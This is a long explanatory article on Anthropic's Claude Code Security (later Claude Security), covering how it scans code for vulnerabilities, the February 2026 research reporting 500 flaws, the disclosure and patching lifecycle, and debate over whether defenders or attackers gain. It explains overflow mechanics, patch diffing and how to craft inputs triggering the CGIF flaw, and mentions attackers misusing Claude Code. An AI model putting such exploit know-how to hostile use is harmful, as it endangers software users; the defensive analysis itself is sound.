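# What Claude Code Security means for open-source software, defenders and attackers

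## What Anthropic launched, and how a software flaw is found and fixed

Claude Code Security is a tool that uses an AI model to read a program's source code, report security flaws and propose fixes. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, launched it on 20 February 2026 as part of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and renamed it Claude Security that April. The launch set off a dispute over whether people who defend software or people who attack it gain more when flaws become easy to find.

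A *bug* is any error in software, and most are merely annoying. A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, such as by reading other people's data or taking over a machine. An *exploit* is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should not allow. Much of the code at issue is *open source*, meaning that anyone may read it, copy it and build it into other products. Each open-source project has one or more *maintainers*, often unpaid volunteers, who decide what goes into the project and respond to security reports.

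Anthropic released the tool as a limited research preview, a trial for a limited number of users. Customers on its Enterprise and Team plans, the subscriptions for organisations, could apply. Maintainers of open-source projects could also apply, and would get free access and a faster decision. The company said it restricted access because an ability that helps defenders find and fix flaws could also help attackers exploit them. Security specialists call such an ability *dual-use*. In *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, Goldman (2026) reported that Logan Graham wanted this ability to give defenders "a leg up". Graham leads the Frontier Red Team, about 15 Anthropic researchers who test the company's models for dangerous abilities. Fifteen days before the launch, his team reported that it had used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source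 software.

### How the tool works

To start a scan, the model reads the codebase (all of a program's source code), works out how the parts interact, and traces data from where it enters the program to where the program acts on it. Tracing matters because many attacks arrive as ordinary data, such as a name in a form, an uploaded picture or a web address. If a program puts text from a login form into a database command without checking it, a stranger can rewrite the command. Other flaws involve no odd-looking code. *Use Claude Security*, Anthropic's help page for the present version, gives the example of a request for order number 123 that returns somebody else's order. Every line of code may do what its programmer intended, but the program doesn't check whether the person making the request is allowed to see that order.

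Next the model re-examines each suspected flaw and tries to prove or disprove it, to remove false positives (reports of flaws that do not exist) before they take up anyone's time. Anthropic has since built a version that runs inside a customer's own Claude Code session, where separate AI agents do the searching and the checking. It is hard to establish how many false reports get through. VentureBeat asked Anthropic at the launch for the false-positive rate before and after the self-check, but its article included no figure.

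Findings that survive get two ratings. The confidence rating is the model's estimate of how likely the flaw is to be real, which is useful because source code alone often isn't enough to tell. The severity rating measures how much harm the flaw could do, which depends on the setting as well as the type of mistake. Under Anthropic's current criteria, a flaw is critical if anyone on the network can use it to read and change data without a login, a victim's help or special conditions. A database flaw behind a login is rated high if an attacker can use it to read and change data, and medium if it exposes only a few harmless fields.

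The model then drafts a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw. A developer inspects the patch on a dashboard, and the tool applies it only if the developer approves, partly because a bad patch can break a working program or open a new hole in it. In the version for Claude Code sessions, an agent that did not write the patch reviews it and runs the project's tests where it can. This agent must confirm that the patch addresses the one finding it was written for, adds no new vulnerability and otherwise leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. If it cannot confirm all three, the user gets a note explaining why instead of a patch.

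### Static analysis and fuzzing

Developers had automated tools that looked for vulnerabilities long before Claude Code Security. *Static analysis* examines code without running it. It is usually rule-based, comparing the code with patterns people have written for known kinds of mistakes, such as an exposed password or outdated encryption. Some tools do more than match text. GitHub's CodeQL, for example, can trace untrusted input to a dangerous function, but only within queries that someone has defined in advance.

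*Fuzzing* runs the program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether any cause a crash. It needs no list of known mistakes, but it does badly with code that runs only when many conditions hold at once. VentureBeat describes such a case in OpenSC, a package for handling smart cards, where Opus 4.6 found an overflow in code that fuzzers rarely reached.

The clearest example of the difference is a flaw in CGIF, a small library (code that other programs incorporate) for GIF images. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which replaces recurring runs of data with short codes and keeps those codes in a dictionary. CGIF's code relied on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. That is nearly always true, but when the dictionary fills up and the compressor resets it, the output can be longer than the input, and CGIF then wrote past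 the end of the memory it had reserved. Opus 4.6 found this flaw by reasoning about the algorithm. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, even tests that execute every line and branch of the code may miss such a flaw, because it depends on a particular sequence of operations.

Fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing in Ghostscript, a widely used program for PDF and PostScript files. The model then read through the project's past changes and found an old patch that added a missing size check. It searched for other places that called the same function, found one in a different file that still lacked the check, and built an input that crashed the program. Such an input is a *proof of concept*, which shows that a vulnerability is real, often only by causing a crash, but is less than a working attack. Ghostscript's maintainers have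 since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic picked these cases from its successes, so they show that the method can find flaws the older tools miss, but not how many it misses itself. The company tells users of its Claude Code version to keep running static analysis alongside it. It also warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings, which wouldn't happen with a rule-based scanner. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

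### What became of the product

The preview lasted about ten weeks. On 30 April 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Claude Security and opened it to all Enterprise customers as a public beta, a version open to a wide group but not yet final. Hundreds of organisations had tried the preview, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). The company also promised access "soon" for Team customers and Max subscribers.

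A rebuilt version followed on 21 October. It makes one deep scan, then examines changes as developers add them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*). The tool marks a finding as fixed when a patch lands and reopens it if the flaw comes back. It also drafts a *threat model*, an account of who might attack the software and what they could reach. The customer can correct this model, which then governs the severity ratings. By Anthropic's count, thousands of organisations have found more than a million vulnerabilities with the tool since April (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*), but the figure doesn't show how many they fixed.

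In December 2026 the hosted product was still in public beta and still open only to Enterprise customers, so the Team customers Anthropic had invited in February were no longer included. Its scans run on Claude Mythos, the company's most capable model for security work. Customers receive the findings but cannot use the model directly. Other Claude Code users can install the Claude Code version as an add-on, also in beta. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, the add-on runs on whatever models the user's account offers and does not include the Mythos scans.

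The terms allow customers to use the hosted product to scan open-source code that is part of their own codebase, but not other people's projects. Since 8 October, maintainers have been able to sign their projects up for free periodic scans through OSS Scanner, a separate Anthropic service described in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

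### The life of a vulnerability

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and the fix reaches the machines that run the software. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. An invented case shows what happens in each phase and where an attacker can get in.

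Suppose a small open-source library makes thumbnails from pictures. One volunteer maintains it in the evenings, and a photo-sharing site, an office suite and a brand of printer all use it. The library allows one byte per pixel, so it calculates the memory a picture needs by multiplying the width and height declared in the file. It stores the result in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295; beyond that, the count starts again from zero. A picture with a declared width of 65,536 and height of 65,537 needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but the library reserves only 65,536. When it copies in the picture, it continues past the end of that space and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it. An attacker who chooses the picture's contents carefully may be able to take control of the program.

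The mistake could stay in the code for ten years. Until the software's maintainers learn of it, it is called a *zero-day* vulnerability. An attacker who finds it during that time is in the best position, because no patch exists and nobody is looking for the attack.

Now a researcher scans the library with an AI model, finds the flaw and makes a picture that crashes the library. She reports the flaw privately and agrees not to publish it until it is fixed or a set deadline passes, often after 90 days. This practice is called *coordinated disclosure*, and the agreed period of secrecy is an *embargo*. The secrecy works only if nobody else finds the flaw independently in the meantime. Such *rediscovery* becomes more likely as more people run capable models over the same public code. In July 2026 the NSA (2026), the American signals-intelligence agency, joined American, Japanese and Dutch cyber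 agencies in publishing advice to software suppliers on handling vulnerability reports. "Long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk," the agencies wrote, as quoted by TechInformed.

Some small projects have no private channel for reporting flaws. Aqua Security's *50 Shades of Vulnerabilities* describes a case from October 2022 involving Binwalk, a tool for examining files. The person who found a flaw in it saw no security policy or contact address, so they posted the flaw publicly with a proof of concept. The official patch came 98 days later.

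In the invented case, the report arrives privately and the volunteer has to *triage* it, which means deciding whether it is true, whether it concerns security and how urgent it is. She runs the picture through her library and sees the crash. Urgency is harder to judge because she has no list of who uses the library. The flaw could be critical on a site that accepts pictures from anyone, but it matters less on a printer that takes jobs from one office. While the report waits, anyone who has found the flaw independently can keep exploiting it.

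The fix is a few lines of code that reject impossibly large pictures. But her repository, which stores the project's code and its history, is public, so anyone can read the fix before users have a new version to install. Aqua Security calls a vulnerability in this state a "half-day". Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a logging library for Java programs, was a half-day for six days, from 30 November 2021, when a maintainer posted the fix publicly, to 6 December, when the first official patch came out. The wait can be longer even in a well-run project. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of 19 days before release for 18 security patches to the Firefox browser.

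Then the volunteer releases a corrected version and publishes an advisory, normally with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared international catalogue. The vulnerability is now an *N-day*, meaning it is publicly known and patched but still open on systems that have not installed the patch. Publication alerts both users and attackers to the flaw. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, a technique known as patch diffing, to see which lines changed and work back to the flaw. In this example, the new size check reveals the flaw almost immediately. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit systems that had not installed a Microsoft patch released 59 days earlier.

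The *patch gap* is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system. When the fix is to a library, the makers of the site, the office suite and the printer must each notice the new version, build it into their product and test the result, and their customers must then install the update. The site's engineers might finish in an afternoon, but the printer may need new firmware that its owner never hears about. PortSwigger's *Patch delays create a ‘window of opportunity’ for observant attackers* describes research which found that a library's security release sometimes comes out long before the notice in vulnerability databases, leaving the makers of dependent products unaware that they need to update. Log4Shell got its CVE number four days after its patch, and until then scanning tools could not detect the flaw on users' systems.

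Commentators on Claude Code Security mostly accept that AI makes discovery faster, but they disagree about whether repair and installation can speed up enough for defenders to benefit more than attackers do. Futurum Group's *Claude Found 500 Zero-Days. Who Patches Them Before Attackers Arrive?* has this disagreement in its title. Maintainers must judge the tool's reports and repair the flaws in whatever hours they have, and organisations that run the software are safer only once they have installed the fix. Attackers can use similar models to search the same public code, or wait for a patch and study it.

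## The case for giving defenders the tool first

Anthropic argued that defenders should get to search first because AI would soon make serious vulnerabilities easy for everyone to find. It spread the argument across the launch post, Logan Graham's interviews with Axios and Fortune, and remarks to VentureBeat by Gabby Curtis, the company's communications lead.

Models already find serious flaws in large numbers. In Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, Graham called the models "extremely good at this" and expected them to get much better. He told Goldman that the improvement showed most in autonomy, since Opus 4.6 can investigate a suspected flaw and use tools to test it. Anthropic's launch post, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), predicts that AI will soon scan a significant share of the world's code.

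Attackers will have this ability too. Curtis acknowledged to VentureBeat that it is dual-use, and Graham told Goldman that attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses faster than ever. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers with suspected Chinese state backing had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations (SC Media, 2026). In a trial with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, Claude imitated an attack on a simulated water treatment plant in three hours, a process that usually takes weeks.

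Graham described the situation to Axios as "a race between defenders and attackers". According to the launch post, defenders who move quickly can find and patch "those same weaknesses" that attackers would exploit. An attacker who finds a flaw first has a zero-day and can use it until somebody notices, but the flaw is no use against users who have already installed a fix. Finding flaws first matters most in old code, where they have built up over decades and the first search with a capable model may turn up many at once.

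Anthropic concluded that it should release the tool early, but not to everybody. Curtis talked about "tipping the scales towards defenders" and being deliberate about the release. Open-source code runs in everything from office systems to critical infrastructure, yet many of its maintainers have no security staff. Giving them free access removes one advantage of attackers with money, who can pay for model time that volunteers often can't afford. Graham told Axios he wouldn't be surprised if AI became the main way of securing open-source software.

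The access restrictions are the weakest part of this case. Anthropic limited access to the product, but the model behind it had been on sale since 5 February, and VentureBeat pointed out that anyone with access to Anthropic's programming interface had the same improvements. Maintainers in the preview got free scans, the self-check and the dashboard, which are useful but didn't give them an ability that attackers lacked. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a blog post about Anthropic's research, objects more broadly that keeping attackers out is probably impossible while other companies offer models. Anthropic applied its argument more strictly in April 2026, when it withheld a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and shared it with a small number of trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. Tessl described the plan as letting those organisations start securing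 critical software before everyone had something comparable.

### The research of 5 February 2026

Most of Anthropic's evidence that models find many serious flaws came from *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*, by its researchers Carlini, Lucas and colleagues. They put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. The machine had ordinary utilities, the Python programming language, fuzzers, and debuggers, which let a user pause a program and inspect what it is doing.

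The researchers gave the model no instructions on how to use these tools and no custom harness, which is purpose-built software that steers a model through a task. Graham said the model had a goal and chose its own methods (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*). If a model can do this work without special preparation, neither maintainers nor criminals need to be experts in building AI systems to benefit from it.

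The team searched for *memory corruption*, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to a piece of data, because it is fairly easy to confirm. It often crashes the program, and when it doesn't, a tool called an address sanitizer can catch it by checking the program's memory accesses as it runs. By contrast, an online shop that shows customers other people's orders keeps running normally, so a person has to decide whether its behaviour is wrong.

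A crash isn't always a serious vulnerability, so the team had Claude criticise its own findings, remove duplicates and rank what remained. Anthropic's security researchers then confirmed each of the early findings and wrote the patches by hand, and the company brought in outside researchers to help as the number of findings grew. Carlini and colleagues counted more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities that had passed this process. Some were in projects that fuzzers had tested for years, using millions of hours of processor time, and some had gone unnoticed for decades. In its launch post, Anthropic went further than the researchers had, describing all 500 as decades-old bugs.

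The February research's focus on memory corruption makes its 500 findings more believable but limits what they can prove. Anthropic advertised Claude Code Security as a way to catch flaws in access control and business logic, and the research didn't test for those.

### The three published examples

Carlini and colleagues described three of the flaws, all of which they had reported to the maintainers. Claude found one of them, in Ghostscript, by searching for places an old patch had missed. That patch had added a size check to font-handling code in gstype1.c, and VentureBeat reports that the unprotected call was in gdevpsfx.c.

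Carlini and colleagues describe Claude using an old fix in Ghostscript only as a clue to a flaw elsewhere, but some readers thought Anthropic was taking credit for an old discovery. The security journalist Dan Goodin had asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone had confirmed the findings. In the thread that followed, *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, one user insisted that the Ghostscript flaw already had a CVE number from 2024. Another replied with the same explanation that Carlini and colleagues give.

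The technique is not new. David Chisnall, a computer scientist, wrote in Goodin's thread that a tool called Coccinelle can already search code for the pattern that a patch removed. He added that OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, expects people who find a security bug to look for similar ones. Few projects use such tools, and having people do the search is so expensive that it rarely happens. Chisnall thought language models suited the job because they are good at loose matching. On his account, the model got the Ghostscript result through a tedious search that almost nobody does, and this took no great insight.

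The OpenSC flaw involves *strcat*, a C function that adds one piece of text to the end of another. It doesn't check whether the result fits in the buffer, the block of memory reserved for it, so the programmer has to. After fuzzing and manual analysis had failed, Claude searched for functions that often cause vulnerabilities and found several strcat calls in a row. They wrote to a buffer of 4,096 bytes, according to Cyber Security News. If a program joins five 1,000-byte pieces of text in a buffer that size, the last piece runs past the end.

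It is unclear whether an attacker could ever make the pieces long enough. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the research "amazing" in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026), but a commenter named Max objected that the OpenSC analysis seemed invalid, or at least didn't make clear how anyone could exploit the flaw. A user in Goodin's thread had analysed one of the examples, apparently this one, and found unsafe functions but no way to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues mention a proof of concept for Ghostscript and for CGIF, but not for OpenSC.

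Of the three examples, OpenSC gives the least support to the description "high-severity", and the project's explanation for the change doesn't settle whether the description is right. An OpenSC developer who proposed a safer function wrote, "The strcat is a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs." Eli Schwartz (2026), who quoted this on a security mailing list, took it to mean that the developers thought the change pointless and made it to stop the reports. This is a plausible guess about their motives.

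CGIF gives the most. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), an entry in the company's public ledger of findings, shows exactly where the library miscalculated the memory it needed for compressed data. For a picture of *P* pixels, the compressor may have to write as many as

1 + *P* + *N* + 1 codes.

These are an opening "clear" code, one code for each of the *P* pixels, another clear code for each of the *N* times the dictionary fills up and restarts, and a closing code. CGIF left out *N* and reserved room for 1 + *P* + 1 codes.

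That is nearly always enough, because a single code usually covers several pixels. An overflow requires a picture that hardly compresses at all. GIF's dictionary has room for 4,096 entries. With 256 colours, 258 of those are already taken at the start, so the dictionary fills after about 3,838 codes and the compressor resets it. If a picture has a million pixels and no pair of neighbouring colours recurs between resets, the compressor needs one code per pixel and resets the dictionary about 260 times. Each reset adds a code, so the compressor writes about 260 more codes than CGIF made room for.

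A fuzzer that supplies random pixels is very unlikely to trigger the flaw. Between two resets, roughly a hundred pairs would recur by chance, each saving a code, and those savings would far outweigh the one extra clear code. But someone who understands the algorithm can construct a picture that triggers the flaw. Carlini and colleagues were more surprised that Claude produced a working proof of concept than that it spotted the mistake.

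The ledger entry doesn't fully match their account. It dates the discovery to 18 December 2025, credits Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.6, and lists the flaw as not yet reproduced by running the code. Both models may have found it separately, or one of the records may contain an error. The flaw itself is hardly in doubt, since the ledger shows a patch on 19 January, the day Anthropic reported it.

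Joe Malcolm (2026) looked for the fixes on the day of the product launch and reported in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that none of the three flaws seemed to have a CVE number. CGIF's fix was in version 0.5.1, but Ghostscript and OpenSC had not yet released theirs. Carlini and colleagues had called all three "patched", which was true of the projects' code, but people running the latest official release of Ghostscript still had a flaw that Anthropic had described publicly two weeks earlier.

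### Doubts about the rest of the 500

With only three examples published, outsiders could not check the other findings. Max complained about this on Schneier's blog, and people in Goodin's thread asked for CVE numbers and links to the fixes. Coordinated disclosure explains much of the silence. Researchers hold back a flaw until the deadline passes or, if a patch comes sooner, until about 45 days after the patch, as Anthropic noted in a later update on Project Glasswing. Published flaws therefore always lag behind what researchers have found, although Carlini and colleagues doubted that the customary 90-day deadline would survive the volume of AI findings.

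Confidentiality doesn't explain the missing totals. One user in Goodin's thread asked whether the model had flagged 500 flaws, 5,000 or 5 million to find 500 real ones. VentureBeat asked Anthropic for the false-positive rate, the number of reported flaws that had patches and the number still in triage, but its article doesn't include the last two figures. Those figures wouldn't have helped an attacker find anything, but they matter to a maintainer, because a tool that needs a team of specialists to throw out nine reports in ten is of little use to one volunteer.

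The research also lacked a direct comparison with other methods. Dave, a commenter on Schneier's blog, argued that Ghostscript is so old and messy that any tool would find something in it, and he wanted to see AI beat ordinary static analysis on standard tests. Carlini and colleagues could point to years of fuzzing that had missed these flaws, but they didn't report trying static analysis or a team of human experts on the same code. So we know the model found many flaws that others had missed, but not how many of the 500 a determined search by other means would have found.

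Another regular commenter there, Clive Robinson, objected that the model had found only new instances of known kinds of flaw. That may be true, but it does little to weaken Anthropic's argument, because attackers can still exploit a flaw of a known kind.

People who had done this kind of work tended to take the results more seriously. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted former vulnerability researcher Thomas Ptacek's reply to readers who had dismissed the 500 as an advertisement. Ptacek warned them not to bet against the models, and thought vulnerability research might suit language models better than any other software engineering problem. The work depends on patterns, there are plenty of public examples to learn from, and a researcher can test each idea by running the program.

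### What Anthropic has published since

By mid-April 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted only 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers. That count understates the total because some projects fix flaws without requesting a CVE number, but it is still far below 500.

In May Anthropic opened a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. For each one it posts a *hash*, a short string calculated from the details of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that nobody has altered them.

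A dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps alongside the ledger gives a figure for false positives. By 2 November the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six of these (6,376) and judged 6,009 of those, or 94.2 per cent, to be real. The figures cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models together, with no separate count for the 500 that Opus 4.6 found. Anthropic's definition of "real" is also generous. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code.

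By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, including 3,225 that it sent directly without the outside check. It knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities.

The severity ratings have held up less well. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainers' figure deserves more weight because they know more about how people use their software, although it covers only the findings they had rated so far. Garrity also found that the ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate (247) than as fixed (202), which made him doubt the share that Anthropic counted as real. He still considered AI very useful for finding vulnerabilities.

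Even if half of the high ratings are too high, the published list includes flaws much more serious than the three from February. One in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, let an attacker forge the certificate that proves any server's identity. Another let an attacker run code on machines with the FreeBSD operating system without logging in. The list also covers the kinds of mistake that the February research left out, including a flaw that let someone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without a password. OpenSC has one CVE on the list, rated low, for a different flaw from the one in February.

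### Results from outside Anthropic

Other groups had reached similar results before the launch. Google introduced Big Sleep, an AI agent for vulnerability research, in 2024. Microsoft announced in April 2025 that its Security Copilot had helped find 20 flaws in open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a computer's operating system.

AISLE, a security start-up, used an AI system to find all twelve of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL's developers announced in January 2026. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts a large part of the world's internet traffic, and specialists have examined it for years. The worst vulnerability was a buffer overflow in the code that reads a certain type of signed or encrypted message, and an attacker might be able to exploit it remotely without a valid key. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, also reported that the system found 13 of the 14 CVEs assigned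 to OpenSSL in 2025. The two counts overlap, since at least one of the January vulnerabilities has a 2025 CVE number.

AISLE has a product to promote, just as Anthropic does, but OpenSSL's own developers accepted and published the twelve flaws, so one for one they are better evidence than Anthropic's 500. They are evidence for something slightly different, though, because *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes a system built specifically to find and repair vulnerabilities, while Carlini and colleagues tested a general model with no special preparation. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* reports that its system also found three of the six vulnerabilities disclosed with version 8.18.0 of curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

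Sean Heelan's result is closer to Anthropic's experiment. Heelan, a security researcher, used OpenAI's o3 model without custom tools or an agent framework, and it found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw was in code for SMB, a network file-sharing protocol. It was a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when that memory may already hold other data.

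In this case, the mistake appeared only if one connection released the memory while another was still using it. Each piece of code could look correct by itself, so o3 had to consider how the pieces might interleave across more than 12,000 lines. VentureBeat reports that static analysis tools had consistently missed the flaw. One flaw can't show how reliably o3 finds others like it, but it does show that the ability was not limited to Claude or to one company's way of testing.

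Broader vulnerability data also shows signs of this change. The research group Epoch AI studied a 2026 spike in published vulnerabilities, using reports from 21 established organisations to exclude low-quality submissions. It judged that easier discovery was almost certainly one cause, though perhaps not the only one.

These results support Anthropic's claim about attackers as much as its claim about models. Heelan used a commercial model that others could also use, and separate groups have already begun to find the same flaws. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity mentions an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. He later counted 18 published findings in the ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases the other finder was evidently willing to have the flaw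 fixed, whereas an attacker would have kept it secret.

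## The critics: fixing is the bottleneck, and attackers gain too

Most critics of the launch accepted that Claude could find serious flaws. Some objected that finding flaws had never been the bottleneck for defenders, and others said that a better way of finding them would help attackers just as much. Nearly all of these critics sold security products or advice, and they often concluded that what they sold was needed.

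### "Never the hard part"

Four days after the launch, Mitch Ashley, an analyst at Futurum Group, made an argument based on the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt developed for factories. The slowest step in a process limits its total output. Speeding up another step doesn't increase that output, and unfinished work piles up in front of the slowest one. Ashley wrote that software companies had already been through this. When they automated the assembly of programs, work piled up at testing, and when they automated testing, it piled up at release.

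Ashley thought security tools reflected the same mistake. For a decade companies had bought products that find vulnerabilities earlier in development. The results had disappointed, he said, because "discovery was never the constraint". The slow steps were triage, testing patches and installing them, and he wanted vendors to automate those instead of building faster scanners. Anthropic's researchers had doubted that the customary 90-day disclosure deadline would survive AI, and Ashley was certain it wouldn't. He agreed with Anthropic about the race between attackers and defenders, and thought defenders who moved quickly would gain. Futurum sells research and advice to technology companies, though Ashley said he held no shares in the ones he discussed.

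Snyk, which sells code scanners that compete with Anthropic's tool, made the same argument from the point of view of a company's security team. Snyk's *Anthropic Just Launched Claude Code Security* follows a typical finding. The security team ranks it and opens a ticket, which a developer gets to three sprints (often six weeks) later. The developer may not have written the code, and the fix may break something else. According to Snyk, a better scanner only adds tickets. But Snyk also thought that models could now reason about code well enough to repair it, and called that the real breakthrough.

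Snyk said an AI-written patch had "a coin-flip chance" of adding a new vulnerability, so it wanted an independent check on those repairs. It based this estimate on BaxBench, a test in which models write server software. Even the best models produced broken or insecure solutions 62 per cent of the time. This is poor evidence about patches, because the 62 per cent includes programs that didn't work, and there are far more ways to go wrong in writing a whole application than in adding a missing size check.

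A separate check would make sense even if the error rate were lower. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Security rollout is an industry wakeup call* (2026), Joshua Woodruff, chief executive of MassiveScale.AI, pointed out that no security team would let one person find a flaw and repair it without a second person reviewing the work. Anthropic's tool requires a developer to approve every patch, but Woodruff worried that busy developers would approve patches without reading them. Reading them takes time, which these developers are short of.

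Anthropic acknowledged the shortage at the start of its launch post, where it wrote that security teams have "too many software vulnerabilities and not enough people to address them". The company has run into the same problem itself. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, its deputy head of security, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that security reviews had to speed up to match. Clinton cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If finding a flaw takes a fifth of the time between the start of a search and an installed fix, then instant discovery shortens the whole process by only a fifth.

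"Never" is still too strong. Ashley and Snyk were thinking of companies with long lists of known flaws, but nobody could have fixed the CGIF flaw because nobody knew about it. Until recently, discovery was the constraint for deep flaws in old open-source code. The critics are more convincing about what happens once discovery is no longer the constraint. On his blog, Crosley quotes Nicholas Carlini, who led Anthropic's February research, as saying that he has many Linux kernel bugs he can't report because he hasn't yet validated them.

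### The arithmetic of the queue

In Pixee's *Claude Code Security Spooked Wall Street. The npm Worm Should Have* (2026), Idan Plotnik, chief executive of the security company Apiiro, estimates that a developer gets 20 new vulnerabilities per sprint. At 15 minutes each, they take 5 hours to review. He also estimates that a mid-size company has 2,000 to 5,000 vulnerabilities that matter to its business, and that these need 500 to 1,250 hours. That is also 15 minutes each, which may be enough to read and judge a finding but is seldom enough to write, test and release a fix, so the total time needed is probably much higher.

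Pixee doesn't explain where Plotnik got these figures, and both companies gain if readers believe them, because Pixee sells automated fixing and Apiiro sells a product for ranking and repairing flaws. Apiiro also released its own AI scanner two months before Anthropic did (Giladi and Coral, 2025, *Introducing Apiiro AI-SAST*). The figures are best read as an illustration of how a queue grows.

Suppose findings arrive at a rate *a* and a developer handles them at a lower rate *h*. Starting from an empty queue, the backlog after time *t* is

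(*a* − *h*) × *t*.

If a developer can spare only 3 hours per sprint for Plotnik's 20 findings, instead of the 5 they need, she gets through 12 and the backlog grows by 8. After a year of two-week sprints, the backlog is 208. If she handles findings in order of arrival, a new one then waits about eight months.

Now her company buys a scanner that doubles the arrivals to 40 per sprint, while she still handles 12. After a year the backlog is 728, three and a half times as long as it was without the scanner, and a new finding waits more than two years. If some of the extra findings are false, she fixes fewer real flaws than before.

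The result depends on *h* staying the same, and Anthropic designed its tool to raise it. If a clear explanation and a drafted patch cut her time per finding from 15 minutes to 6, she can handle 30 findings per sprint, which is enough for the original 20 but not for 40. To keep up with 40, she would have to handle each in four and a half minutes. The tool can therefore shorten or lengthen the queue, depending on whether it speeds up handling more than it adds new findings.

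In CRN's *Why Frontier AI Models Are Creating A Vulnerability ’Storm’*, Plotnik said that more vulnerabilities are also arriving because AI coding agents are creating new ones while AI models uncover old ones. He called the result "a major storm" and said Apiiro could automatically fix any type of vulnerability these models find. If that were true, the queue he warned about in February would largely disappear, at least for Apiiro's customers.

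The formula also gives every finding equal weight. A developer who can pick out the two dangerous findings in 20 and fix them first gains a lot even if the backlog keeps growing, because most of the flaws she leaves are nearly harmless. Anthropic's severity ratings are meant to make this possible. But they would have to be better than the ratings in its ledger of open-source findings, where maintainers rated far fewer flaws critical or high than Claude did.

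The time people spend on security can also change. Venture in Security's *Anthropic won’t kill cyber, but it will kill some companies* argues that most companies now rely on nobody finding their flaws, and that easier discovery will force them to make repairs they have been putting off. This is plausible for a company that has a budget and could lose customers, but much less so for a volunteer, who can't hire anybody and may give up the project.

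In *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, Forrester, which sells advice to companies that buy security products, expects the shortage of human time to ease only in new code that AI agents write, maintain and keep correcting. Old code and open source were not built for that, and few organisations would trust an AI system to make large changes to them unsupervised. Anthropic found its 500 flaws in this kind of code.

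### Attackers get the same ability

A long queue does harm when somebody hostile finds a flaw while the report on it is waiting.

Oliver Sild runs Patchstack, a company that protects websites, mostly ones built with WordPress. *Anthropic brings ‘frontier cybersecurity’ to Claude Code as cyber stocks slide* (Sawers, 2026) quotes him as saying that Google and OpenAI already had similar tools and that none were open to everybody, "because they are all dual use". Sild expected people to keep using and abusing technology as before, and the "cat and mouse race" between attackers and defenders to continue.

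Sild was right that the idea wasn't new. *Anthropic just validated that AppSec is the biggest opportunity in cybersecurity*, from Endor Labs, another security vendor, dates the previews of Google's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark to October 2025. He was less accurate about access. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025) had introduced a command that let developers ask Claude to look for vulnerabilities and fix them. The tool was simpler, but its release supports his larger point, since some of the ability was already in general use six months before Anthropic restricted the new product.

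By May he had gone further, saying in webhosting.today's *The old way to sell security in hosting just broke* (2026) that hackers get powerful tools first because they can make money with them, while defenders assume that nobody will target them and spend too little. He was wrong by then about access to the best models, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April. But the small website owners Patchstack deals with weren't in that group, and he may well be right that they make less effort than hackers do.

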